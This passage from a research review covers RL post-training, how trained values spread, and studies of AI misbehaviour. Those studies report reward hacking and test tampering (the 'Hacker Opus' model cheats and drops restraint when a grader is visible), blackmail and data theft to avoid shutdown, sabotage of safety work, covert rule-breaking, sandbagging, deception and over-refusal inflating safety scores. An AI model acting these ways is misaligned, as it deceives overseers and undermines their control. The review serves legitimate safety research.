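Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt at any problem in a test. It scores 5% with one attempt per problem and about 96% with 64, because the chance that all 64 fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. A trained model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60% with either one attempt or 64. The trained model's score is twelve times as high with one attempt, but the base model scores higher with 18 or more.

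In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared publicly available models, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In the team's own training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

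A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer, so the team read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics questions that the models sometimes got right. The base model produced at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 of these questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests.

By contrast, a small model trained to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its own base model at every number of attempts. Imitation often transfers worse than reinforcement learning, but it can teach a model methods it would not have found by itself.

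Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. They also suggested that models might need practice over many rounds of interaction with an environment. K2-Horizon's office-work specialist had such practice, and it improved both with one attempt and with 32. That counts somewhat against a general ceiling, although the original model might still overtake the specialist if both were given more attempts.

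Training can be very useful even if it only draws out abilities the model already had. A high pass@256 is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A program can check attempts at a sum, but nobody can reliably tell which of 256 plans for a mission to Mars would work. When answers are hard to check, users care mostly about whether the first attempt is right.

It is also hard to distinguish a rare ability from a missing one. If a task requires 20 correct decisions in a row, a model that makes each one correctly half the time completes the task in about one attempt in a million. Even with 1,024 attempts, it has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 95%, it succeeds in 36% of attempts. Measured by pass@k, this would look like a new ability, although the model could already make every decision correctly.

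### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a stranger result that seemed to support the elicitation view. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 beforehand, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
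| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer, one the original model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed about the same or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. The two OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than any of the models' training data. The other rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

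Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the model's habit of writing solutions as Python code, which it cannot run. Before training, 65% of its answers used code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a rise to 100% only 11.5. Using code more often therefore explains at most about half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, unless the model also improved within each style.

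The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* offers one explanation for why random rewards can favour a habit, based on a limit in the training algorithm on how far one update can usefully move a word's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 90% can then fall to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible. The limit therefore restrains only falls, so random changes do not quite cancel out, and words the model already favoured become more likely. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers another explanation, in which training activates shortcuts to memorised answers. The weak gains on AIME 2025 fit that explanation, though those questions were also harder.

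Some of the original gain probably came from understating the model's starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several papers of this kind understate how well the model does before training, and that reinforcement learning should at least beat a better prompt. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary on a company blog, estimates that a fair starting score would cut the gain from correct rewards to about 15 points and from random ones to about 5. But correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points whatever the baseline, because both runs start from the same score, and that difference is the part of the gain that depends on the answers being right.

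A model trained with random rewards would therefore make a good control for studies of transfer, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls. These controls matter most for Qwen models, which much of the research on transfer between domains uses. On some models only correct rewards worked, so the experiments do not show that models learn nothing from correct rewards.

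### Learning to combine known functions

Ordinary tests cannot settle the dispute because nobody knows exactly what a model's pre-training data contained. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in turn to "tiheass" gives "tiheas" and then "saehit".

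Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately by imitating correct solutions. The researchers then hid the function definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways, using only some of the functions. They tested the copies on combinations of the remaining functions.

| Second stage of training | Two functions (% correct) | Three functions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
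| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

The first row addresses the concern about the 20 decisions. The model in that row applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time. If only reliability at each step mattered, it should have solved roughly 81% of problems with two functions and 73% with three. Most of its failures came from mishandling the combination. In an analysis of errors on three-function problems, more than half of its answers ignored the combination, for example by analysing just one function, and more than a third misunderstood how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored the combination, and most of its remaining mistakes were errors in applying a single function.

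On problems with one or two functions, extra attempts closed the gap between the model trained on combinations and the model it started from, as in Yue's experiments. On five-function problems, the gap instead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found no new abilities because they trained and tested models on problems the models could already solve.

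Huan and colleagues, working on mathematics, credited transfer mainly to training on a model's own output, whatever the training signal. The second row complicates that conclusion, because both methods used the model's own solutions and only one worked well. Reinforcement learning also penalises failed attempts and continually samples new ones, and either of these could explain the difference.

To test transfer to another task, the team used Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 99 from 95, 14 and 18, for example, a player can use 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including combinations of string functions raised it to 35%, although the model never practised Countdown with rewards. The 15-point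 difference between the last two is the fairest measure of what combining added. A model with the same practice in combining string functions but no basic training in Countdown failed completely.

This is the clearest evidence that a method, separate from knowledge of any subject, can transfer between tasks. But both tasks are artificial, and their steps are easy to tell apart. Success on longer chains may also reflect an ability to keep going. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse the two.

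### Disagreement about where combining comes from

Other experiments also found that practising skills one at a time doesn't reliably teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to more than 69% accuracy, and found that they usually failed when a problem needed two skills together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practice on individual skills helps much less with combined tasks. Developers should therefore prefer training on whole tasks to training on separate skills, even though exercises in a single skill are easier to check.

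It is less clear whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models worked on chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. If the models had first imitated some two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples it produced no improvement, even though the models had each individual skill. The paper notes the tension with Yuan's result. One possible reason is that Yuan's model practised on pairs, which it could sometimes solve, while these models went straight to longer chains and may have had no successes to reinforce.

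A test with larger models also produced evidence against Yuan's finding. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, as well as the Llama model that Yuan's team used, write short programs from known operations. They report that supervised fine-tuning supplied the ability to combine operations, and that reinforcement learning preserved this ability without extending it to deeper combinations. A handful of examples with no shorter solution was enough to supply the ability, while ten times as many examples that allowed a shortcut had no effect. This matches the theoretical argument that variety helps only if it rules out shortcuts. Since both studies used the same Llama model, model size cannot explain the disagreement, and Yuan's finding seems to depend on the task and the earlier training.

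### How much earlier exposure training needs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models from scratch to control everything the models learned. The models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on generated arithmetic problems. A problem might give the number of elephants in one part of a zoo and ask for a total that depends on it. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

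Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's first attempts at such problems but never raised pass@128, whatever the model practised on. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, practising on those with 11 to 14 raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The team calls this narrower range the *edge of competence* because the base model could occasionally solve problems in it. Practice on problems the base model had already mastered, or on ones far beyond its ability, did not bring the same gains.

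On this account, the earlier findings are both right, but they describe problems at different distances from what the model already knows. Yue's team tested subjects that pre-training had covered heavily, where the base model already found most of the solutions if given many attempts. The Interplay paper contrasts this with ProRL, a 2025 project that improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks at which base models do badly.

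The team's second experiment changed the story's setting but kept the arithmetic the same. Pre-training included problems of every length in one setting but only the simplest two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model did not learn to solve problems in that setting. At 1%, it learned to solve even the longest ones.

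Half of the practice was in the second setting, so it wasn't an unseen domain for that stage of training. The experiment shows how much pre-training exposure a model needs before rewards can teach it in a new setting, which is a more modest result than transfer to a setting it never practises. It is also unclear how the 1% threshold, roughly 100 million tokens here, would apply to a real model. If the number of tokens matters, pre-training on trillions of tokens would pass the threshold for a great many subjects, but if the share matters, few specialised subjects would reach it.

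### Leaving the combining to a program

Another approach is to give part of the job to ordinary software, because networks combine skills poorly. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies the *harness*, the program that controls what a model sees at each step. Most harnesses show the model a growing record of the whole job, which soon looks unlike anything in its training.

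The paper's preferred design, the Recursive Language Model, keeps long material outside the model. To count the spam in 10,000 messages, the model could write a short program that divides the messages into batches, sends each batch to a fresh copy of the model and adds up the results. Each copy gets a familiar kind of task, even if the whole job is far longer than any in training. The paper calls such steps *locally in-distribution*.

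The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Inside this harness, scores on the long tasks rose along with those on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. The model also applied what it learned inside the harness to new subjects that needed the same plan. For example, training on finding texts with a similar writing style carried over to finding similar mathematics problems.

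Transfer was much weaker when the plan was different. On eight harder tests that did not directly share the structure of the training tasks, the same training raised the average from 15.3 to 22.3 for the 30-billion-parameter model and from 46.1 to 48.5 for a stronger one. A specially trained version of the stronger model reached 58.5, but another AI system had designed its practice tasks after studying examples of the same kinds of test. The method is therefore a good way to train a model for known kinds of task, but this result is poor evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar ones.

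Another experiment shows that a network can be much worse at combining tasks than at doing them separately. The team took 87 tasks that the specially trained model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in random sequences of four. If the tasks did not interfere, the model should have completed about 90% of the sequences, but it completed 55.2%. Training it further to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness raised this to 77.5%, while suggesting the handoff in the prompt without that training lowered it to 47.2%.

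Outside tests are still small. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, reports that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the positive transfer with a 4-billion-parameter model. Hurley herself tested whether a model would apply a learned plan to a task it does not suit. The trained model did not apply the wrong plan more often than the original model, and the one result that suggested harm varied in size with the random seed.

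It may not matter to a developer whether the network or the program around it (the harness) generalises. But a harness helps most when a job divides easily into familiar pieces, as counting spam does. For a job like winning an election, finding those pieces can be the hard part.

### New combinations of old parts

The best-supported kind of novelty is a new combination of skills that a model already has. Calling this "elicitation" understates how much it covers. Yuan's 25 functions can form 625 chains of two and nearly 9.8 million chains of five, so a model that learns to follow any chain can solve far more of them than it practised. Much of mathematics and programming also consists of combining familiar steps into long sequences. Pre-training could therefore limit which basic skills a model has and still leave it able to solve an enormous range of problems.

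None of these experiments shows that rewards can give a model a basic skill it lacked entirely. Yuan and colleagues leave that possibility open, and reinforcement learning has taught such skills to game-playing agents that started from nothing, though only after a great deal of trial and error. The largest language models in these experiments are also far smaller than frontier models and were trained for much less time, so the experiments cannot establish a permanent limit.

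This suggests that a model could learn from programming how to follow a definition through five contract clauses that refer to one another. It would also need component knowledge, such as how judges read an ambiguous clause, which would have to come from pre-training, practice on legal tasks or documents supplied with the job.

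## Experiments on how trained values spread

The first striking evidence that trained values can spread came from teaching models to behave badly.

### From insecure code to dangerous advice

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write computer code full of security holes. The model then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about this research, the model suggested that a bored user take random expired medicines, offered only money-making ideas that involved theft or violence, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

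The effects of morally neutral training can also spread like this. Some of the same researchers trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American Pipit. The model's answers then reflected other attitudes of that century, including the claim that a woman's place is in the home.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, measured the size of the effect in a related experiment at OpenAI. They took a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and fine-tuned it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Its scores fell by an average of about 33 points out of 100 on two health tests and 36 on three tests of good behaviour outside health. That is a transfer ratio of about 1.1, meaning that scores fell about as much outside health as within it. However,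 the tests use different scales, and no comparison model had the same amount of fine-tuning on sound medical advice, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the damage.

Yudkowsky was among those who speculated that emergent misalignment was very good news, because if a little training in bad behaviour can make a model bad in general, a little training in good behaviour might make it good in general. In 2022, however, he had argued that values have no common core for training to find. Astral Codex Ten points out that a disposition this easy to change could change back just as easily, and that a sufficiently capable system might eventually settle on consistent principles that people dislike.

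### Cheating, and permission to cheat

Few developers deliberately train models to write insecure code, but many accidentally reward cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied the effects of such rewards in 2025 by teaching models about reward hacking, then training them in environments with flaws they could exploit. The models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety work.

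Timing alone is weak evidence that the cheating caused the other misbehaviour, because both could have appeared once the model became capable enough. An experiment that changed how the task was framed is more informative. Wichers and colleagues described *inoculation prompting* in 2025. Developers instruct a model to misbehave during training, which makes it less likely to misbehave later without the instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a similar change to their training reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour.

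A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions trains it to disregard what people want, while rewarding it for cheating on request trains it to obey. The rewarded answers can be identical in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the answers alone what else the model is learning.

A model that learns to cheat doesn't always misbehave in other ways. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's Claude Opus model on the worst environments they could find, many of them malformed or impossible to complete honestly. Astral Codex Ten reports that the resulting "Hacker Opus" cheated in dozens of ways on benchmarks. On tests of behaviour that didn't involve hacking or grading, it did no worse than ordinary Opus. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape to the open internet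 when someone tried to talk it into "going rogue".

Hacker Opus would do these things, however, if the prompt said that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. It had apparently learned to drop its usual restraint whenever a task looked like a test, much as the CoinRun agent had learned to run right wherever the coin was. This is reassuring about ordinary conversations but less so about agents, since anyone who wants a dangerous job done may be able to present it as a graded exercise.

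It isn't clear why training on insecure code changed a model's behaviour in general and learning to cheat did not. The graded environments gave the model an obvious cue for when to cheat, which the code examples may have lacked. Claude's earlier training in good behaviour may also have been harder to undo.

### Rewarding good behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues designed their main experiment to test whether good behaviour also spreads. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, *corrigibility* (accepting correction or shutdown), *metacognitive transparency* (making assumptions and uncertainty visible) and planning for what could go wrong. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in twelve domains, including health, law, creative writing and games.

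In an engineering example from Jagadeesh and colleagues, a warehouse director wants the status lights on the robots to look brighter before important visitors arrive for a tour in 50 minutes. Changing the lights means updating the software of 620 robots, most of which are busy. A flat refusal would not meet the marking criteria, which reward an answer that finds the least risky way to make the change, sets out when to abort and how to undo the update, and says plainly that some risk remains.

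These conversations made up only 5% of the reinforcement-learning data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the other 95%. The control model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained entirely on the standard mixture. This is a much better control than the untouched base model used in many studies of reasoning.

The trait-trained model scored 60.7 out of 100 on new conversations of the same kind, which covered seven of the traits, while the control scored 40.6. The team then used 53 tests that it had not built for this purpose, covering deception, reward hacking, safety, health and mental health. In a second run, all the trait data was about health, and the tests covered other subjects.

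| Domains in the trait data | Tests | Better than control | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 53, of all kinds | 44 | 30 | 3 | 9.1 |
| Health only | 19, none about health | 17 | 14 | 1 | 11.3 |

The transfer ratio for the twelve-domain run is 9.1 divided by 20.1, or 0.45. Huan and colleagues' model trained on mathematics had a ratio of 0.36 for science, programming and health care, even though the comparison was more favorable to it. The two figures come from very different tests, and some of the 53 test items covered subjects that were also in the trait data. Still, the figures are not evidence that values transfer less well than reasoning.

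The average doesn't show that the trait-trained model did no better than the control on nine tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't say which tests these were, so readers can't check whether the failures have something in common, such as long tasks or strong temptations.

### Training on health alone

The health-only run is the strongest evidence that good behaviour transfers between subjects. Its largest reported gain was on impossible programming problems, which a model can pass only by cheating. The health-trained model scored 40.0, compared with 13.6 for the control. Scores also improved from 59.5 to 66.3 on a test for deception in the model's written reasoning, and from 94.0 to 98.3 on questions about its goals and preferences. The score on a test of general misalignment improved from 84.0 to 87.7, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

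The size of the benefit in programming may depend on which tasks the team uses and how it scores them. In a separate analysis of impossible programming tasks, the model trained on all twelve domains and its control both cheated about half the time.

The team also did the reverse, leaving health and science out of the trait data and then testing the model on health and mental health. The model still improved across ten such tests, including some with marking criteria written by physicians, so practice in the tested subject wasn't necessary.

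In a summary of the work on OpenAI's blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues say that the health-only result initially surprised them. Health could be an unusually effective training domain because a conversation about symptoms often calls for honesty, caution and concern for the person all at once, which a conversation about chess openings may not. Further runs, each using trait data from a different single domain, would show how much the result depends on the domain chosen.

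To test whether the conversations or the rewards mattered, a further control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. The resulting model was not significantly better than the ordinary control on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model was significantly better on seven. The model therefore needed rewards for handling difficult ethical situations well, not just practice with them.

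### Refusals, real users and better coding

A model can raise its score on many safety tests by refusing to answer. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of prompts in the behaviour tests, compared with 13.2% for the control. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations, and from 7% to 40% on a test about users who become emotionally dependent on the model.

To see whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11 points. But seven of those tests measured the trained traits themselves, and there the average gain was 19.9 points. On the other thirteen it was 6.1. Three tests of deception and scheming hardly changed:

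| Test, on prompts that neither model refused | Control | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in written reasoning | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| Deception about images and other media | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| Secretly breaking rules | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Deceptive use of software tools | 5.0 | 12.2 |
| Cheating on impossible programming tasks | 14.5 | 36.4 |

This comparison is strict because it excludes every case in which the model improved by refusing, even though refusing is sometimes right, as when an agent declines to falsify a log. Still, the figures suggest that on some honesty tests, training changed how often the model took part more than it changed what the model did when it took part.

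Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products, with measures to protect privacy, which should make them harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. The average gain over all 53 tests was 9.1 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may have recognised some of the artificial tests, or real conversations may have left less room for improvement, since artificial tests are often designed to provoke bad behaviour.

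The trait training also improved abilities. Scores rose from 71.5 to 76.2 on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and from 23.4 to 30.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. These gains are surprising from a small amount of practice in fairness and caution, though planning for failures and admitting mistakes may well help with software. Because the training changed more than values, part of the gain on the behaviour tests could come from the model understanding its situation better.

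### Resistance to bad influence

A value that transfers widely is of limited use if the next user can override it, so the team added instructions to the prompt telling the models to play a careless medical adviser, then gave them five health and mental-health tests. The control model's average score fell from 39.5 to 14.4, while the trait-trained model's fell from 45.5 to about 33.6. When the instructions described a careful adviser instead, both models improved by about nine points, so the trait training hadn't simply made the model ignore its instructions.

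The team also gave the trait-trained model the same fine-tuning on bad medical advice that had caused emergent misalignment in the model without reinforcement learning. The figures are changes in points:

| Test | Without reinforcement learning | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −35 | −31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −30 | −21 |
| General misalignment | −36 | −8 |
| Questions about goals and preferences | −46 | −7 |
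| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | −27 | −16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice nearly as thoroughly as the other model, but the damage spread much less beyond health. Its average loss outside health was about 40% of its loss within health, compared with about 110% for the other model.

This result doesn't show that the traits caused all of the protection, because the comparison model had been through no reinforcement learning, unlike the control in the rest of the paper. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and code might give the same protection, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The missing comparison would be easy to run, since the team already had a suitable control.

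### Reading about well-behaved machines

Teaching values through text takes fewer resources than teaching them through rewards. Some researchers also worry that models trained on internet stories about AI turning on people might learn that this is how AI behaves. In 2026, Tice and colleagues tested this idea, called *self-fulfilling misalignment*, by training models on invented documents about AI systems. Models trained on documents about misbehaving AI chose the better-behaved option in about 60% of multiple-choice questions, compared with about 75% for models trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

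OpenAI used the same collection of documents in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), with a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems behaved well, such as a film plot in which an AI monitor in a data centre chooses to be honest. Another was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behaved badly, such as a news feature about a monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw. A third was trained on neither set. All three then had the same reasoning training, on tasks such as mathematics and code. They had no safety training, which could have obscured the effect of the documents.

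The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original study. Some of those questions had been the starting point for the documents. The differences were smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were a little less closely related to the documents.

The difference between the two document-trained models largely disappeared on five of the seven chat tests. On the other two, the model that had read about good AI did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. Both models matched or beat the model that had read neither kind of document on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that any reading about alignment may make the subject more prominent in the model, whether the stories end well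 or badly. On tests of agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The two studies are compatible. Tice and colleagues found a real effect on tests that resemble the documents, and OpenAI's experiment shows how quickly that effect fades as the tests become less similar and the model is trained further. The experiment can't rule out better results from more text, other kinds of text or an earlier start in pre-training.

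OpenAI also found that scores on all the chat tests except blackmail rose during the reinforcement learning, even though it rewarded only reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* had found that models trained by imitation became less safe as their reasoning improved. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but training on a model's own output may damage its values less than imitation training does, just as it does less damage to unrelated skills.

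### Explaining the reasons for a rule

Other teams have had more success with documents that explain why a model should behave in a certain way. Chloe Li and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained models on memos, reports and case studies about their intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples of the behaviour. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a demonstration in which two identical models learned the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and not Brie de Meaux. The model first trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values then took more pro-American positions on policy. The other model's documents attributed them to affordability, and it came to prefer accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

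Training on the same behaviour can therefore produce quite different values, and text can influence which of them a model learns. This is a smaller example of the ambiguity between the truth and approval goals, and here the developers could resolve it without adding examples of new behaviour. The explanation had to be explicit, because merely including the values and the behaviour together in the training data didn't help enough.

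The main experiment tested agents that learn they are about to be shut down and could prevent it by blackmail, spying or stealing data. The figures give how often the models behaved harmfully:

| Training | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 54% | 68% |
| Deliberative alignment | 14% | 48% |
| Documents explaining the values, then examples | 7% | 5% |

These effects are far larger than any in OpenAI's study. But Li and colleagues followed the documents with examples of good behaviour, while OpenAI followed them with reinforcement learning on reasoning. Li's method has not been tested with that kind of training afterwards, and the experiment covered only one form of misbehaviour. *Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 study by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, is somewhat encouraging. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, it found that documents about the reasons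 for good behaviour worked better than demonstrations alone, and that some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning.

### Training against covert actions

OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, the middle row of that table, trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Guan and colleagues reported in 2024 that this improved behaviour in situations outside the training. The method's uneven results on the two Qwen models show that such transfer can depend heavily on the model.

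In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested the method as a defence against *scheming*, in which a model secretly works towards goals its developers don't share. Scheming is hard to measure directly, so their tests count *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. They also showed that a good score can mislead, because a model may pursue an undesirable goal while its behaviour looks aligned. Training that penalises the covert actions it detects could remove the motive for them or teach the model to hide that motive.

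Jagadeesh and colleagues used two of these tests on their trait-trained model, which had no special training against covert actions. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 68.0% to 39.4% on one test and from 91.3% to 67.8% on a test of deceptive tool use. To find out whether the model was hiding its misbehaviour, they had another model read its reasoning and try to detect it. They scored the detector with:

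monitorability = share of bad cases it caught × share of good cases it cleared

This figure rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on the first test and from 0.858 to 0.888 on the second. It should have fallen if the training had taught concealment. The result is good evidence against the simplest kind of hiding, in which a model plans its deception in writing, but it provides little evidence about whether a model deceives without writing its plan down.

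Models may also behave well because they know someone is watching, which OpenAI raises as a limit of its own experiment. Observation is a problem in practice too, since Hacker Opus acted quite differently, and worse, when it could see a grader. Tests can therefore make a model's behavior look better or worse than it would be unobserved.

### A character learned from text

Training on bird names can affect a model's view of women, and training on health conversations can affect its behaviour as a programmer. The leading explanation is the *persona selection model*, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out in 2026. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character because it has to predict what they would write. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When an example fits one character better than another, training on it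 makes that character, and the rest of its behaviour, more likely.

An invented calculation shows how few examples this could take. Suppose a model starts out 99% likely to act as a careful programmer and 1% likely to act as a malicious one. The careful programmer writes insecure code 5% of the time and the malicious one 50%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by ten:

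odds after n examples = (1 ÷ 99) × 10ⁿ

The malicious character's probability rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the user had asked for insecure code as an exercise, both characters would have supplied it equally often, so the odds would not have changed. Inoculation prompting is meant to achieve this. Real training doesn't carry out this calculation, but the same explanation accounts for bad behaviour, good behaviour and bird names.

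In 2025, Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity in models that corresponded to toxic characters. Strengthening those patterns made a model misbehave across a wide range of tasks. In related work, Tom Dupré la Tour found that fine-tuning on bad advice suppressed patterns connected with explaining and advising, and that reactivating them could restore good behaviour. These experiments provide stronger evidence than observing that several kinds of misbehaviour appear together, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and watched the effects.

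The idea has so far been less successful at prediction. A research group trained models to have more or less of each of 24 tendencies, then measured how each change affected the others. The group invited forecasts before releasing its results, according to *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026). With missing forecasts counted as predictions of no change, the best of the sixteen entries drew on human psychology. Its predicted ranking of the effects had a correlation of 0.30 with the real one, compared with a highest achievable score of about 0.85. An entry called PersonaAxes tied for the lowest score, at 0.19. All sixteen beat chance, so the spread is partly predictable, but nobody could yet use these forecasts to decide whether a training set is safe.

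Developers also can't rely on reading the data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through only supervised fine-tuning. It had odd traits, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Both traits seemed to come largely from the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, while deleting the prompts did not. The persona selection model is one of seven explanations they consider for why filtering fails.

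### Measuring what training selects for

The character account describes where a trait might come from, but not whether further training will make it more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that change how often a trait appears during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and reports checking it on several models and training pipelines. The aim is to identify which pressure makes a bad trait more common, so developers can remove the cause.

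The simplest such pressure follows from the formula for reinforcement learning. As an invented example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a programming task. Two tamper with the tests and pass. Of the eight honest attempts, two pass and six fail. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 0.4, and each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.22 and each failing one −0.82. The tampering attempts average +1.22 and the honest ones −0.31, so training makes tampering more common. If the checker catches the tampering and gives it no reward, the tampering attempts average −0.50 and the honest ones +0.13, so training makes honest attempts more common.

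Such a calculation covers one trait on one task, but a trait can also become more common because training on a different task rewards something related. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) describes a framework in which rewarding a behaviour improves the skill involved and strengthens the motive behind it, and both then spread to similar tasks. In the "behavioral selection model" from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a pattern of thought becomes more common if it leads to behaviour that training selects, but the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was beforehand. Hacker Opus fits this model, since its training environments selected for cheating, while its earlier training had made helping terrorists very unlikely.

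*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, predicts that training in more varied environments makes a model more likely to become *reward-seeking*, meaning that it reasons about what will earn reward and does that. This is awkward for companies that want thousands of varied environments. The reasoning is similar to the description-length argument for general reasoning: finding out what the grader rewards works in every environment, whereas a separate good habit works in only one kind. Variety could therefore favour a general motive that nobody intended, as well as a general method of solving problems. This remains a prediction from a simplified model, and it assumes that graders keep rewarding what such a motive produces.

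### Correct values or a broad trait

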